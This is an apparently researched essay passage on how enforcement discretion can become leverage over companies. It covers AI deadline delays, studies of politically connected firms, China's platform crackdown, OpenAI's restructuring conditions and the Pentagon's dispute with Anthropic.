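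Postponing a deadline gives companies a reason to wait next time. If a company believes a new deadline has only an even chance of holding, the penalty it expects for missing it falls by half, even if enforcement afterward would be strict. Companies that prepared early have a reason to want the law to start on time, so that their competitors must also spend money on compliance. Postponement disappoints these companies, which might otherwise have supported enforcement.

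There was a reasonable case for the delay, though, because the technical standards that explain how to comply were not ready. Enforcing the duties without them would have left many companies guessing. The early work may not be wasted either. A bank that tests its lending software for bias reduces its risk under discrimination law and will need the same tests in 2027. WSGR Data Advisor advised companies to keep preparing, although law firms earn money from such preparation.

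Frontier developers had less reason to conclude that European deadlines are flexible. Their duties and the Commission's power to fine them both began on schedule, and the first formal requests arrived within weeks.

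## When does discretion over enforcement become leverage over a company?

The European Commission spared some AI companies a formal demand for information because they had already been open with the Commission. An official with the same discretion could use it as leverage by offering to spare a company in return for something unrelated, such as jobs in the official's home region.

### How a widely broken rule gives its enforcer power

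Leverage is strongest when nearly everyone is breaking the rule. Suppose a state requires ten AI developers to use "adequate" safeguards, a word so vague that a court could find all ten in breach. The attorney general can obtain a $50 million fine against a developer but has the staff for only one case a year. If she picks the developer at random, each one's expected penalty is $5 million a year.

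Now suppose she tells the developers that each must build a $20 million research center in the state, and that she will sue one of those that refuse. A developer that refuses alone expects to lose $50 million, so it agrees. If two refuse, each has an even chance of being sued and expects to lose $25 million, which is still more than the center costs. Refusing is cheaper than building only if at least three developers refuse. If all ten agree, the attorney general gets $200 million worth of research centers without filing a case. If all ten refuse, each loses only $5 million on average.

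The attorney general's leverage depends on both the vagueness of the rule and her discretion over whom to target. If the rule were clear and nine of the developers obeyed it, those nine could safely refuse to build a center. If she always chose her target by lottery, building a center would not lower a developer's risk. She also has a reason to keep the rule vague, since a ruling that defined "adequate" would leave her unable to threaten careful developers.

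### Two views of official threats

McChesney (1987), in *Rent extraction and rent creation in the economic theory of regulation*, explained how politicians can profit from rules they never impose. Economists had mostly studied how politicians create profits for an industry, for instance by keeping out competitors. McChesney added that politicians can threaten profits an industry already has, then accept campaign contributions or other benefits for leaving those profits alone. A company will pay up to the amount it expects to lose. One of his examples was a 1981 Federal Trade Commission rule that required used-car dealers to disclose known defects. Dealers lobbied and donated, and Congress vetoed the rule the next year.

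The donations don't prove that Congress extracted anything, because the members who voted for the veto may have agreed with the dealers all along. The theory is generally hard to test, since a successful threat leaves no law or penalty behind and so looks the same as a proposal that politicians dropped on its merits.

Wu (2011), however, defended threats in *Agency Threats* as an alternative to formal rules when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, as they often are after a new technology is invented. He thought threats were much harder to justify in mature industries. His argument seems to suit AI, because an agency can withdraw a mistaken warning more easily than a formal rule.

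Brito (2014) replied that agencies often use informal pronouncements to avoid review and other kinds of accountability. He was especially concerned about threats that an agency has no legal power to carry out. A company that gives in to such a threat never gets a court ruling that the agency lacked that power.

Wu and McChesney are partly discussing different threats. Wu describes an agency that wants a company to change a practice that worries it, while McChesney describes a politician who wants to be paid. But the conditions that Wu thinks justify threats also make payment easier to obtain. In a new industry, more companies could be in breach without knowing it, and there are few precedents for judging whether an official's demand is normal.

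### Do companies with connections get lighter penalties?

Researchers can rarely observe private demands, but they can check whether companies with political connections get better treatment. Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, found that American companies and executives with long-term political ties through contributions and lobbying were less likely to face enforcement by the SEC, the securities regulator, and paid lower penalties when it prosecuted them. Contributions helped more when they went to politicians well placed to press the SEC, and lobbying helped more when the lobbyists had worked at the SEC.

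Connected companies may fare better for other reasons, such as having better lawyers. Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, found that the SEC reviewed connected companies' financial reports more often, raised more issues and involved more senior staff, which an agency protecting these companies would hardly do. The extra attention might explain some of Correia's result if it leads companies to fix problems before they become violations. *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2015) raises the possibility that politicians influence the SEC on behalf of voters as well as donors. For example, they might want it to be lenient with a large local employer.

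Close elections provide a better comparison because luck plays a large part in them. Heitz, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, used 4,805 yearly records of American companies that had donated to candidates for Congress between 1980 and 2010, and looked only at races decided by less than five percentage points. This let them compare companies that gained connections when their candidates narrowly won with otherwise similar companies whose candidates narrowly lost.

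Companies that had backed more winning candidates incurred fewer and smaller penalties under the Clean Air Act than companies that had backed fewer, even though the Environmental Protection Agency investigated both groups about equally often and their emissions did not differ detectably. When the share of a company's candidates who won was 32 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), its total penalties were about 4.4% lower. The effect was stronger when the politicians had more influence over the agency, and when the company was more important to those politicians.

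The 4.4% is only a rough guide, because most companies paid no penalty in a typical year. The study is more useful for showing that favor made no visible difference to which companies the agency investigated, but did affect whether officials then imposed a penalty and how large the penalty was.

Studies by Correia and by Heitz and colleagues show that discretion can benefit companies with connections, which gives other companies a reason to seek connections before any official asks for anything. Neither study found an official making a demand. Discretion can also serve a rule's purpose, as it did when inspectors in Gujarat used it to find the worst polluters.

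### China's lenient AI rules and its platform crackdown

The law professor Angela Zhang argued in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that Chinese AI rules are strict on paper but lenient in practice. The main rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services offered to the public to meet broad duties such as upholding "core socialist values" and respecting intellectual property. A draft from that April would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data and would have set specific fines. The final version requires effective measures to improve accuracy, omits those fines and exempts systems not offered to the public.

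Zhang read the rules mainly as a signal that the government wanted the industry to grow, and warned that leniency could leave regulators too slow to prevent accidents. Officials have been stricter about political content, which developers must filter before they can launch a public service.

Zhang's book *High Wire* (2024) describes how an earlier period of leniency ended. Chinese internet companies had made many acquisitions without reporting them to the antitrust authority, partly because the legal status of their ownership structure was unclear, and the authority had tolerated this for years. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticized financial regulators, and less than two weeks later they halted the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant Group. In December the antitrust authority began fining companies for unreported deals. The following April it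 fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for pressuring merchants not to sell on rival platforms, then gave 34 internet companies a month to correct their own violations.

In August 2021 President Xi Jinping called for "common prosperity". Tencent promptly pledged 50 billion yuan to social causes, and Alibaba pledged 100 billion two weeks later. The government could defend its earlier fine against Alibaba on the merits, since antitrust law exists to prevent that sort of conduct, but no antitrust rule required these donations. A senior official said they were voluntary, and there is no public evidence that anyone promised lighter enforcement in return. But the companies had a strong reason to volunteer because they had just learned how exposed they were. The government eased the campaign in 2022 as the economy slowed.

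If most Chinese AI developers are bending broad rules that nobody enforces, they are in much the same position as the platforms before 2020. Some have already received requests unrelated to the AI rules. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator, which also registers public AI services, had told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips. The regulator may never have linked chip purchases to registration, but a company that needs its goodwill to register the next product has reason to comply.

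### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2025 it wanted to turn the business that the charity controlled into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state and could have gone to court to stop the plan. Even a delay past the end of the year would have let SoftBank, a Japanese investor, cut its planned investment from $40 billion to $20 billion.

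In October 2025 Bonta agreed not to oppose the plan, and a published memorandum set out what OpenAI had promised. On safety questions, the new corporation's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit can order extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI must also notify Bonta before making major changes to its governance.

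*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes "concessions" won through an investigation and "extensive negotiations", including a commitment that OpenAI will stay in California. OpenAI called its talks with the state constructive and said it had changed its plan because of them. Some nonprofit groups that had opposed the restructuring thought Bonta had settled for too little.

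OpenAI had some bargaining power too. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported in September that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the plan, although the company denied that it intended to move. This makes the commitment to stay hard to interpret. It may have been meant to help the state's economy, or Bonta may have wanted to keep the charity's assets within his jurisdiction.

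### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government used its powers as a buyer to put pressure on Anthropic, and the dispute did not start with an alleged breach of any rule. The Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated surveillance by AI.

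The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an account of what followed, based on facts that neither side disputed:

1. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply its models without the restrictions.
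2. On February 26, Anthropic publicly refused.
3. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
4. On March 3, Hegseth formally made the designation, relying on a four-page memo. The next day, the memo's author emailed Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

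According to The Jerusalem Post, the government said it acted because Anthropic refused contract terms, not because of the company's views on AI safety, and argued that the restrictions could disable military systems during operations. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company embedded in military systems shouldn't be able to veto lawful operations. Elected governments have a better claim than a software company to decide how a country fights, but the department could have acted on that principle by buying from another supplier.

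On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticizing it in public. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

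Anthropic lost a parallel case over a second supply chain law that Hegseth had used. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion under that law. The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

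The two rulings leave Anthropic free of the wider ban but still excluded under the second law. Even a complete victory would not restore its military business, since the Pentagon can choose other suppliers and had finished about two thirds of its switch by June, according to MeriTalk. Agencies outside the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's products. TechSpot reported that a separate agreement with the administration in June let the company release its Fable and Mythos models after a shutdown over security concerns.

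Anthropic kept its two restrictions despite the threat, but the threat worried other companies. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it, and trade groups told Lin that contractors had no clear guidance on work that included Claude. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from an association of technology companies, argues that the appeals ruling increases contractors' uncertainty. A developer that wants military contracts now knows that it can be dangerous to restrict how the Pentagon uses its models, but it doesn't know which restrictions would be safe.

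### What courts can stop

American courts have set some limits on this kind of pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun group alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's insurance regulator, told the insurance market Lloyd's about violations common in the type of policy it sold to the group's members. She allegedly said she would be less interested in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment, because officials can't coerce private companies in order to suppress views they dislike. Lloyd's was in the same position as the ten invented developers, since Vullo could choose which of many violators to pursue.

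Lin relied on *Vullo* when she rejected the government's argument that a contract dispute involves no protected speech. But *Vullo* would not help a developer if an official pressed it for cheaper software or local jobs. Vullo herself didn't have to pay anything, because an appeals court ruled in 2025 that the law had not been clear enough at the time to hold her personally liable.

In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled that a condition on a building permit must serve the same purpose as refusing the permit would. A California agency had agreed to let a couple rebuild their beach house only if they let the public walk across their beach. The Court has not extended this principle from land use to regulation in general.

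Companies also have little chance of proving selective enforcement. A defendant normally has to show that officials spared others in the same position and acted from an unlawful motive. Leniency toward a company that gave in is even harder to challenge, because courts presume that they should not review an agency's decision to leave a violation alone. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that agencies are better placed than courts to decide how to use their limited resources. This presumption makes sense for ordinary priorities, but it also protects leniency that an official grants as part of a corrupt bargain.

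### Four tests for leverage

Because courts catch only some leverage, it helps to have other ways of telling it apart from ordinary priority-setting:

1. Did the enforcer publish its criteria before making the demand?
2. Did it treat similar companies alike?
3. Does the demand serve the purpose of the rule?
4. Could a court review the decision before the company had to give in?

| Test | China's platform crackdown | OpenAI's restructuring | The Pentagon and Anthropic |
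|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Partly. Detailed antitrust guidelines for platforms followed years of tolerance | Partly. The law on charities was settled, but the safety conditions were new | Weak. The first law defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary |
| Like treatment | Mixed. Many companies paid fines, but the action against Ant followed a speech | Unclear. No other charity was in a similar position | Disputed. Other models were no safer, but Hegseth said their makers had raised no such concerns |
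| Tied to the rule's purpose | Yes for the fines, no for the donations | Yes for safety, doubtful for staying in California | Disputed |
| Court review | Little in practice | Possible, but delay was expensive | Yes, after the government had acted |

The purpose test is the most informative. OpenAI's charity existed to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, so protecting its safety work was part of Bonta's job, even though no statute required a safety committee. The donations in China had no such connection to antitrust law.

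Whether the Pentagon used its discretion as leverage depends on how one describes its demand. A buyer can reasonably want unrestricted use of what it buys. A supplier that could disable a weapon mid-operation would be dangerous, but Anthropic couldn't do that. Hegseth's other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, also weakens his case because it would have treated the company as essential to national security. An early order from the appeals court, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, described Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses as the "impetus" for the designation. This is the clearest example of leverage of the three, because Hegseth stated the threat together with what Anthropic had to do to avoid it. If the appeals ruling stands, the exclusion was lawful, but a lawful power can still be used as leverage.

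Outsiders often lack the information needed to apply the second test, so OpenAI's objection that California singled it out is hard to judge. The fourth test is weaker when a company can't afford a long court case. Anthropic could afford months of litigation against the government, but a small developer might have to accept the terms before a judge read its complaint.

An enforcer can make its conduct easier to check by publishing its priorities and any commitments it accepts in return for not acting. Anyone can compare OpenAI's safety conditions with the charity's purpose because California published the memorandum. If a regulator makes threats in private, even for the good reasons Wu describes, outsiders cannot make that comparison.
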